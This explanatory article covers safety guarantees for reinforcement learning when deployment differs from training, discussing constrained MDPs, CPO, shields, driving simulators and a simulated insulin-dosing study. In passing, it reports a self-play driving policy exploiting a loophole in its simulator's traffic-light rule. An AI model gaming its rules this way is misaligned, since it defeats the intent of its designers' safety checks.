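# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning when the real world differs from the training environment

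## Reinforcement learning and the closed-world assumption

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total future score. Researchers have used the method to train programs that beat the best human players at Go, and developers of driverless cars also use it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number that measures harm and tries to keep it below a limit. Proofs that an agent will respect the limit usually rest on the closed-world assumption that the agent will work in the same environment in which it trained, which does not hold on public roads.

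### A driving agent and its mathematics

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a reinforcement learning agent in simulation to drive in Tartu, Estonia. They aim to have it drive a real car there, but it has not yet done so. The agent's environment is everything outside its own decision-making, including the streets, the other road users, and even the tyres and brakes of the car it controls. Every tenth of a second, the agent receives an observation listing its own speed and size, the next points on its route, the 63 nearest objects and the 200 nearest pieces of road line. It responds with an action, which is a steering angle and an acceleration. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, here a neural network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers. The reward is 0.25 points for each route point reached, plus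 small amounts for keeping to the lane, minus penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. An episode is one run of 20 to 40 seconds, after which the simulator sets up a new scene. The other moving cars follow copies of the same policy, a setup called self-play.

The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as $M = (S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A further distribution, $\rho$, gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means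 that the present state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, whatever happened earlier. The agent searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

A driver never observes the complete state, so the description also needs an observation rule, $p(o|s)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ when the true state is $s$. In the Tartu simulator, the road's grip is part of the state but not part of the observation.

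Safety enters through the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for harm and a cost limit. For episodes of fixed length $H$, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem without discounting:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big] \le d$$

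Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else has a cost of 0. A limit of $d = 0.001$ then allows an average of one collision per thousand episodes.

The Tartu agent has no such limit. Its designers subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, with larger penalties at higher speeds. They choose the penalty's weight at random so that the simulated traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers. The penalty discourages collisions, but how many still occur depends on the training. A CMDP fixes the permitted number. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a common way to solve a CMDP is to raise the penalty while the measured cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the cost is below the limit.

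### Why the errors happen in a simulator

Trial and error on a real car is possible when errors do little harm. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road in 11 episodes and 15 minutes. A human sat in the car and took over whenever it strayed, and the episode ended if the speed passed 10 km/h. Nobody can teach a car about collisions at 50 km/h this way, because the car would have to crash to learn from them. The amount of experience required is another obstacle, since one version of the Tartu policy trained on 630 years' worth of simulated driving, in eight to ten days.

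Testing on the road is slow for the same reason. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), showing with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and a change to the software can require new evidence.

The simulation gap is the difference between how the simulator in which an agent trains behaves and how the real world behaves. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) treats the simulator and reality as two MDPs that can differ in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Lambertenghi and colleagues instead sort the gap by the parts of a driving test: the road scene, the other road users, sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, the mechanics of steering and braking, and the onboard computer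 with its software. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and gives engineers false confidence, while one that is harder produces false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults the real car does not have.

The Tartu team saw the gap between simulation and reality in their first agents, which took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage because the simulator put no limit on tyre grip. The team had to add one. It is harder to establish how much any particular gap matters. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap, and only 61 reported more than one family of measurements, such as sensor agreement together with vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes.

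### What the assumption says

Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, call a world closed when its states, actions and transition dynamics stay fixed for the life of the agent. For a safety guarantee the list has to be longer. Training and use must share

- the set of states $S$ and the set of actions $A$,
- the transition probabilities $P$,
- the distribution of starting situations $\rho$,
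- the observation rule $p(o|s)$,
- the reward rule $r$ and the cost rule $c$.

The guarantee needs all of this because expected cost depends on the environment as well as the policy. It is a sum over situations of how often the policy gets into each one, multiplied by the cost of what it does there. That frequency depends partly on the policy and partly on $P$ and $\rho$. Suppose a policy collides in one of every thousand dry episodes and twenty of every thousand wet ones. If 5 per cent of training episodes are wet, its expected cost is 0.00195, which meets a limit of 0.002. In a month when 60 per cent of trips are wet, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.0124, about six times the limit, even though training included both wet and dry episodes.

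Go satisfies the assumption almost perfectly. The rules fix the board, the legal moves, the position that follows each move and how the winner is determined. A program that applies these rules reproduces the game exactly, so there is no simulation gap. Only the opponent can differ between training and a match, and the opponent can make only legal moves. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol, learned before the match and then stayed frozen, as did other celebrated systems. They argue that this worked because the environments were stationary or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was brief or local enough that the world had no time to drift.

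*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents with superhuman results at Go and video games as particularly prone to failure when the environment's mechanics change. Peng and colleagues give the example of house rules in *Monopoly*. People adjust to them within a turn or two, but a small rule change can ruin a trained agent's play.

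### How a road changes each part

A road is an open world, a setting where objects, behaviour, dynamics or rules can appear that were not in training. Distribution shift is the wider term for any difference between the situations met in training and in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by what changes and when. Five things can change: the starting situation, the observation rule, the way hardware and software carry out the policy, the transitions, and the reward rule. The change can come between training and use, during use, or both. Obstacles that move by a fixed rule are part of the environment the agent learned, so a shift occurs only when the rule changes. The five do not include the cost function, so a safety claim has to add it.

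A new kind of vehicle, such as a delivery robot that crosses the road on its own, is part of the starting situation if it is there when the trip begins, and is introduced by a transition if it appears later. The Tartu agent receives only sizes, positions and speeds, not labels such as "bus" or "pedestrian", so its policy would receive the robot as a small rectangle. The observation would not show that the robot stops and turns differently from anything in training.

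Road layout is also part of the starting situation. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark in which seven learning methods trained on highways in the CARLA driving simulator and then drove on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. The best method lost about 58 per cent of its reward, and every other method lost more than 80 per cent. One method, SVEA, had done slightly better than in training under mild changes of weather and light, but it lost 96 per cent of its reward on the new layouts. The percentages are approximate because the training scores come from published graphs, and the methods are now old. The results are still a good reason to distrust claims that a method is "robust" when they don't specify the kind of change.

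Wet asphalt changes the transitions by lowering the friction coefficient $\mu$, which limits the tyres' acceleration and braking to $\mu g$, with $g = 9.81$ m/s². In training, the Tartu team drew $\mu$ from between 0.7 and 1.3. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives about 0.7 for dry road, 0.4 for rain, 0.28 for snow and 0.18 for ice. The policy's hardest braking command is 4 m/s², and even the slipperiest training road supports 6.9 m/s², so in training the tyres could always deliver the commanded braking in a straight line. Stopping from 50 km/h then takes about 24 metres, compared with 35 on snow and 55 on ice. Rain barely affects the straight-line stop, but it lowers the highest speed for a bend of 20-metre radius from about 42 km/h to 32. One of the two Tartu policies also has no memory of earlier moments, so it cannot use them to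 infer that the car is sliding.

Rain does not always have this effect. In the braking tests in *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters*, a minibus stopped in 12.39 metres on dry asphalt, 11.06 metres on wet asphalt without puddles, and 46.44 metres on black ice. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for simulating hazardous driving conditions, uses a friction coefficient of 0.34 for a flooded road. Standing water and ice, more than dampness, take a car out of the Tartu range.

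The transitions also include the habits of other drivers, because the agent experiences their decisions as part of how its environment changes. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters, and hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case. Both cars ran the same policy, which had developed its own convention for who goes first. A human driver who expects the car on the side road to wait does not share that convention, so the collision-free result is little evidence of how safely the policy would handle an encounter with that driver.

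A dirty sensor changes the observation rule, because the same street produces different measurements. Sisask and colleagues trained their policy with perfect observation and call this a more fundamental limitation than the policy's other faults. Observation errors can have a large effect. In results that Wibowo and colleagues take from another benchmark, small random errors in a simulated running robot's observations cut its reward by 84 per cent, while errors with the same spread in its actions cut it by 34 per cent. The two disturbances may not be equally severe, even though their spread is equal. The onboard computer can also introduce a shift if it rounds numbers more coarsely than the training computer did, because the same observation can then lead to a different action.

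Rules can differ even between two simulators. The Tartu team penalised a car for touching a stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation when the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car crossed the line earlier. The team inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 84 per cent of them to this mismatch.

Cones that close a lane on a real street have a similar effect. The agent should now avoid the lane, but its map still shows the lane as open, its route still runs along it, and the training reward still favours driving in its centre.

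### Changed values and novelty

Ice and traffic cones both break the closed-world assumption, but they call for different remedies. The Tartu simulator already has a friction parameter, so an engineer worried about ice can widen its range. As its designers describe it, the simulator has no setting that closes a lane, so someone would first have to think of cones and then add them.

Researchers on open-world learning call such cases novelty, but they define it differently. SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, defined novelty as whatever violates the assumptions, stated or unstated, in an agent's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the programme's list of eight places where novelty can arise: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. *NovGrid*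 (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a broad definition that includes changes to a familiar thing's properties, such as an agent moving two squares at a time instead of one. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) uses a much stricter definition, under which new entities, states and operations must have no overlap with those the agent already knows.

The strict sense of novelty is more useful for a safety claim because it marks where the mathematics no longer applies. In this sense, a shift is novel if it introduces something of a kind the training model could not represent. In practice, an engineer can test for this by checking whether any setting of the simulator's parameters would reproduce the situation. If so, the engineer can at least ask how bad the worst setting is; otherwise, there is no range of settings over which to take a worst case.

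Whether a change counts as novel depends on the agent's simulator. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) calls novelty "an agent-specific concept". A dirty sensor is novel to an agent whose simulator has perfect sensors, but if the simulator includes adjustable sensor noise, the dirt is just a changed value. The difficulty is with novelties that designers have not thought of, since they can turn any others into parameters.

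### Shrinking the world, or learning on

One response is to restrict the conditions in which the system operates. An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times for which a driving system is approved. Restricting a car to Tartu, by day and above freezing, avoids most of the ice but not the cones, which also appear on dry streets at noon. Even the 250 metres of private road that Kendall and colleagues used were not a closed world, because other drivers turned up wanting to use the road. The team had built in an "undo" command that discarded such episodes from the training, but a car in service has no such command.

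Behdin and colleagues argue instead that an agent should never stop learning if a reward signal remains available after deployment, because no finite training can prepare it for everything in the world. They have evidence from commercial code completion and ride matching, where a bad decision leads to a rejected suggestion or a longer wait. An agent that kept learning on the road would learn partly from crashes, and each update would produce a policy that the earlier safety evidence does not cover.

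Driverless taxis already carry passengers on public streets, so the failure of the closed-world assumption does not prevent deployment. Can anyone still guarantee that a learned policy will keep harm below a stated limit, under assumptions that hold on real roads?

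## Stating the guarantee: what is promised, how surely and on what assumptions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by the strength of their safety guarantees into those with soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. Stronger guarantees require more knowledge of the world before training starts, and that knowledge is hard to get on a public road.

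### Three strengths of guarantee

A method with soft constraints builds safety into the training objective, either as a penalty in the reward or as the cost limit of a CMDP, which covers only an average over episodes. The agent may try any action, so it can be unsafe during training, especially early on. It usually becomes safer with practice, but Krasowski and colleagues stress that there is still no formal guarantee. The method needs no model of the car or the road, because the agent learns which actions are dangerous by trying them. Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses soft constraints, and Krasowski and colleagues consider them promising where unsafe actions do little damage.

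The number in a probabilistic guarantee can be the chance of harm in the world or the confidence that the guarantee holds. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the chance of harm. It describes a shield, a separate check that blocks or replaces an action it cannot verify as safe. The probabilistic version permits an action only if the agent could afterwards keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state, within a fixed number of steps, below a threshold. Confidence is the chance that what the method has learned about the world is accurate enough for the guarantee to hold.

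*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence-type guarantee that also covers training. It proves that the real expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode with high probability. The algorithm draws many versions of the system's dynamics from a statistical model and accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays within the limit, with a margin, in every version. If at least one version is close enough to the truth, the real expected cost is also within the limit.

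The proof needs a starting model of the dynamics and a known bound $B$ on how far reality departs from it. It also needs at least one policy that is safe under every departure the bound allows, as well as assumptions about noise and smoothness. Without assumptions of this sort, Vignola and colleagues note, nobody can certify any policy as safe. The starting model can be a simulator, in which case $B$ is a bound on the simulation gap. Their formula for a sufficient number of versions, $M$, shows how much depends on it:

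$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \varphi)}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that no version is close to the truth, and $\varphi$ grows as "close" becomes stricter. With four state variables, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varphi = 0$, its most favourable value, the formula gives 32 versions for $B = 1$, about 13,700 for $B = 2$ and about 300 million for $B = 3$. Vignola and colleagues call the requirement conservative and found that far fewer versions worked in practice, but the proof does not cover a system that uses fewer.

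Some probabilistic guarantees cover only part of training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, with confidence $1-\delta$, zero constraint violation after an estimation phase in which the policies may be unsafe. Running that phase on a real street instead of in a simulator would be dangerous.

A hard guarantee covers every state the system can reach, both during training and in use. Software works out all the states an action could lead to and permits the action only if each of them is safe and leaves another safe action available. If the system starts in a verified state, it can always stay in verified states. This requires a conformant model, one whose predicted outcomes include everything the real system can do. The model can be imprecise as long as it predicts too many outcomes rather than too few, because the software then forbids some safe actions but never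 permits an unsafe one.

On a road, a conformant model has to include everything other drivers might do. If they might ram the car at any moment, almost no action can be verified as safe. Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers therefore often weaken the property to "legal safety", which leaves out unavoidable violations that others cause. A car with a hard guarantee of legal safety can still be in a crash that someone else causes.

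### How training enforces a cost limit

Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) are two standard ways to train under a cost limit. A Lagrangian method uses the adjustable penalty that Kushwaha and colleagues describe. With $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost, the quantity to maximise is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

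Training changes the policy to raise $L$, then changes the multiplier $\lambda$ in proportion to $J_c(\pi) - d$, keeping $\lambda$ at or above zero. The multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so the guarantee applies only to the policy that training converges to, as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) adds that with neural networks even that policy may exceed the limit.

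Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to keep every policy along the way close to the limit. At each update, the algorithm runs the current policy $\pi_k$ and estimates how small changes to it would affect reward and cost. It chooses the change with the best estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost within $d$ and the new policy within a distance $\eta$ of the old one. If no such change exists, it makes an update that only reduces cost. The estimates get worse as the policies move apart, so the cap on distance also caps the violation:

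$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J_c$ is a discounted cost, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change, over all states, in expected future cost when the new policy chooses one action in place of the old. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, values chosen for illustration, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the new policy raises the chance of a crash by one percentage point in a single state, the bound is 14 crashes per episode above the limit. The theorem is correct, but this bound rules nothing out, because an episode that ends with a crash can contain only one.

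In their 2017 experiments with simulated robots, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept costs close to the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got a different result on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. On a scale where an unconstrained method's violations equal 1, CPO scored 0.59 and two Lagrangian methods scored about 0.02, though the Lagrangian methods got only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained method's reward. They attribute CPO's result to approximation errors, which they say matter on harder tasks. They had also left out a learned failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in the 2017 experiments.

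Both methods' results apply only to the training environment. Achiam and colleagues define a CMDP with one transition function and one distribution of starting states, and $J_c$ is an average over both. The algorithms estimate $J_c$ from training episodes, and neither the multiplier nor the bound has a term for different transitions. Either method could have produced the policy in the earlier example, which met its limit in training and broke it in a wet month. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at random for every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a layout. But Ray and colleagues did not separate training layouts from test layouts, and the same generator produces both.

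### What a cost limit means for a fleet

Suppose a fleet gives 500,000 rides a week, each crash has a cost of 1, and the policy exactly meets a limit of 0.001 crashes per ride. The fleet then averages 500 crashes a week. To average one, it needs a limit of 0.000002, or two in a million. Even then, if crashes are independent, about one week in four will have two or more.

The period a limit covers matters as much as the number. If the limit of 0.001 applies to a 30-second training episode, like the Tartu agent's, a 15-minute ride contains 30 episodes, and the fleet could have nearly 15,000 crashes a week.

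Könighofer and colleagues show how a shield can have the same problem. In their example, a risky action has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the requirement allows a 10 per cent chance over four steps. A shield that considers only the remaining steps permits the risky action every time, because the agent could always be careful afterwards. An agent that takes the action four times has a 34 per cent chance of disaster.

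Benchmark limits are on a different scale. Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ for episodes of 1,000 steps, and Tetteh and Fleming still used that limit in October 2026. The cost is 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as being inside a marked hazard, so the limit allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5 per cent of steps. For a car that acts ten times a second, that is 2.5 seconds of unsafe behaviour in a 100-second episode. This cannot be converted into a crash rate, because the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on. *SCPO* (2023) lists limits from 0.2 to 25 for episodes of up to 250 or 300 steps.

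Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit on average cost suits costs such as battery use or wear, but that where any violation is a catastrophe, using one confuses the safety requirement with a setting of the training algorithm. They set the limit to zero instead. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that violations have zero probability. None of the eleven methods they trained met this limit on a task in which a robot must reach goals among dense hazards. The safest completed 88 per cent of episodes without a violation but earned a negative reward, while their own method completed 68 per cent and earned a positive reward.

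An average also hides how harm is distributed. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average is 10, well within a limit of 25. If the cost only records whether a crash happened, the average is the crash rate and leaves out severity. Even if crashes are weighted by severity, an expected-cost limit treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, as Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. If a scrape costs 1 and a death costs 1,000, a policy can offset one more death by avoiding a thousand scrapes.

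### A checklist for any claimed guarantee

Readers need seven pieces of information to judge a safety claim. The table gives them for the illustrative fleet and for a typical benchmark result, Tetteh and Fleming's test of CPO on PointGoal1. In this task, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards.

| Entry | CPO on PointGoal1 | Fleet (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Average cost of at most 25, at 1 per unsafe step | No crash, with "crash" defined |
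| Unit of exposure | One episode of up to 1,000 steps | One ride |
| Probability | Empty | At most two crashes per million rides |
| Confidence | Empty | 95 per cent |
| Conditions | Unstated: same simulator, same layout generator | Named streets, by day, above freezing |
| Who checks the conditions | Empty | Onboard software and control-room staff |
| What happens when they fail | Empty | The car stops at the roadside |

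CPO met the benchmark's only requirement, a limit on average cost, with an average of 19. But the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 139, and it earned a reward of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three methods that exceeded the limit. The table includes no probability because the limit applies to an average.

The averages come from three trained policies with 100 test episodes each, and Tetteh and Fleming attach no confidence level to them. One hundred episodes would be very little evidence about a crash rate, because 100 rides without a crash show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 crash-free rides, and showing that it is below two in a million takes about 1.5 million, or three weeks of the whole fleet's driving.

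The last two entries are empty because a benchmark's conditions cannot fail while the simulator stays the same. Driving research has similar gaps. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. The most common measures were success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and an overall driving score, and the review lists safety guarantees and transfer to real roads among the open problems. A collision rate in CARLA gives a property and perhaps a unit of exposure, but it does not identify who would notice that the street no longer resembles the simulator.

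Stronger guarantees cover more of the list. Vignola and colleagues state a confidence level and their conditions, including the bound $B$. Under a hard guarantee, the probability of a violation is zero if the model is conformant. Neither proof includes a check that its conditions still hold in deployment. For the final entry, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, when the system enters a state from which the shield can no longer guarantee safety.

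### When the cost function is wrong

Every other entry depends on the property, and the property covers only what the cost function penalizes. In Safety Gym's version of PointGoal1, the scene includes a fragile vase, but Ray and colleagues set no penalty for hitting it. A policy could hit the vase in every episode and still have a cost of zero.

Omissions like this are more serious in driving. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) includes a driving benchmark that assigns a cost of 1 when the car hits an obstacle or leaves the road. The cost would stay at zero if the car ran red lights without hitting anything, or braked so abruptly that two cars behind it collided. A correct proof that the expected cost is zero would therefore not rule out either behavior. Adding a rule for red lights would not necessarily solve the problem, because one self-play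 policy, described in the next section, found a loophole in its simulator's traffic-light rule.

Hard guarantees have the same weakness. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system classifies objects correctly.

Some critics conclude that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. They also expect a rule such as "do not strike a person" to transfer between tasks better than a reward does. Krasowski and colleagues are less optimistic about learning from human feedback, because people find it hard to convey constraints that apply only rarely or under particular conditions. Many road dangers are of this kind, so someone still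 has to compare the cost function with the ways people actually get hurt in traffic.

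## Testing whether a policy stays safe outside its training environment

A policy that stays within its safety limit in training may exceed it elsewhere, and the limit doesn't indicate by how much. The most direct test is to run the trained policy in environments it wasn't trained in and count the violations. One clear failure refutes a claim that the policy is safe in general, but passing proves little about environments that weren't tested.

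### How to run the test

Researchers can test an agent on whole environments held out from training, such as game levels, patients or cities, just as they test an image classifier on pictures it did not train on. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to safety in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They split their environments into separate training and test sets, froze the policy after training, and gave it one attempt at each test environment. Freezing matters because further learning would change the policy being considered for approval. They separately measured the share of environments the agent solved and the share that ended in catastrophe. These measures differ because an agent can fail without doing damage, for example by running out of time.

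The first environments were grids of 25 squares with one goal and one square of lava. Even with 1,000 grids to train on, the standard agent still walked into lava on new ones. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained agents reduced these catastrophes, and so did adding a blocker, a classifier trained on the agent's past accidents to stop dangerous moves. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent solved fewer test grids with the blocker than without it, possibly because the blocker also stopped safe moves.

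In CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin, combining five agents barely reduced falls into the lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect the cause is the delay between a fatal move and its result. In the grids, the fatal move comes one step before the lava, whereas in CoinRun the agent jumps several steps before it lands and can't change course in mid-air. Disagreement among the five agents helped predict a fall one step ahead, but it helped less over ten steps. The Tartu agent makes ten decisions a second, so at that rate a one-step warning would give a human a tenth of a second to take over.

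These results are old and come from small agents, and the test was mild. All the environments shared the same transitions and rewards, and the same generator produced the training and test layouts. Such a test can reveal that an agent has memorised its layouts, but it doesn't test distribution shift, which would require changing at least one item on the list of things that training and use must share.

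### Eight safe algorithms on unseen patients

Diabetes treatment is a harder test because the same dose of insulin lowers one person's blood sugar more than another's. In MDP terms, each patient has different transition probabilities, and the agent does not observe the physiology behind them. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes without one. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, which the simulated patients do not always follow.

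Researchers tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including CPO and the Lagrangian methods PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag. For each type of diabetes and each of three age groups, each algorithm was trained on one patient in one-day episodes. The resulting policy treated nine other patients, without further training, in episodes lasting seven simulated days.

Kwon and colleagues graded the policies on clinical measures rather than on the cost used in training. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The risk index rises as blood sugar moves towards dangerously high or low levels. A policy should achieve a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5.

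| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
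| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patient but neither on the unseen patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, which is two to three more hours a day at unsafe blood sugar levels. The eighth, PCPO, avoided a drop only because it had controlled blood sugar badly from the start.

Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient to imitate the scarcity of patient data, so we can't infer much from the size of the gap about an agent that trains on hundreds of patients. But the gap appeared with every algorithm, even though they enforce the limit in quite different ways. Each algorithm kept the cost down for its training patient, which is all that a CMDP requires.

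### What the diabetes shield recovered

The same study's remedy is to add a shield without changing the policy. Before each recommendation, the shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every available meal size, and forecasts blood sugar for each pair. It penalises pairs whose forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too high.

The forecast can adapt to a patient the policy has never treated. The forecasting model learns a set of typical patterns of change in blood sugar. For a new patient, it calculates the weighted mixture of these patterns that best fits recent readings, without retraining.

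A short theorem supports the shield. The clinical limit for low blood sugar is 70 mg/dL, so the shield's threshold of 80 leaves a margin $\varepsilon$ of 10. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates blood sugar by more than $\varepsilon$ during the forecast period. An action whose forecast stays above 80 then keeps the patient above 70 with at least that probability.

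The software enforces the check less strictly than the theorem assumes. An action that fails becomes less probable but remains possible. The forecasts also stop influencing decisions when blood sugar is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made the shield overreact. The theorem therefore gives no protection where low blood sugar begins. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

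The shield raised time in range most for type 2 patients with a pump, by 14 percentage points with PPO-Lag and 13.5 with CPO. For type 1 patients, six algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points and the other two gained nothing. For type 2 patients without a pump, PPO-Lag gained 4.5 points, but blood sugar also became more variable.

Excluding PCPO, only two of the 21 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type met both clinical requirements without the shield, based on average results. With the shield, 14 did, but a third still failed. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse. It corrected high blood sugar so strongly that the patient's level fell too low, then recommended food, which raised the level again.

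All of these patients are simulated, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unreported meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. The shield assumes that recent readings predict the next few hours, instead of assuming that the patient resembles the training patient. This new assumption is easier to check during treatment.

### Gigaflow and the case for scale

Driving researchers have trained agents on far more variety than a single patient provides. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 small worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. One neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At their price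 of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

The variety comes mainly from the drivers. The simulator has only eight maps, with 136 kilometres of road in total, though it stretches and flips them at random. Each road user has its own randomly drawn reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it controls but not those of the others, so it cannot identify reckless drivers in advance and has to learn to handle them.

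Some skills appeared only after a great deal of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million simulation steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, they sometimes merged from the farthest lane, and after 100 billion, every car got through in every trial.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then froze the policy and ran it on three outside benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, the last two of which use scenes from recorded traffic. It beat the best specialised system on each. They also examined each collision. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or because the scene started with road users overlapping, four involved pedestrians who could not react, and two happened after another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097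 scenes, and they judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They made these judgements about their own system, but they published videos of the incidents.

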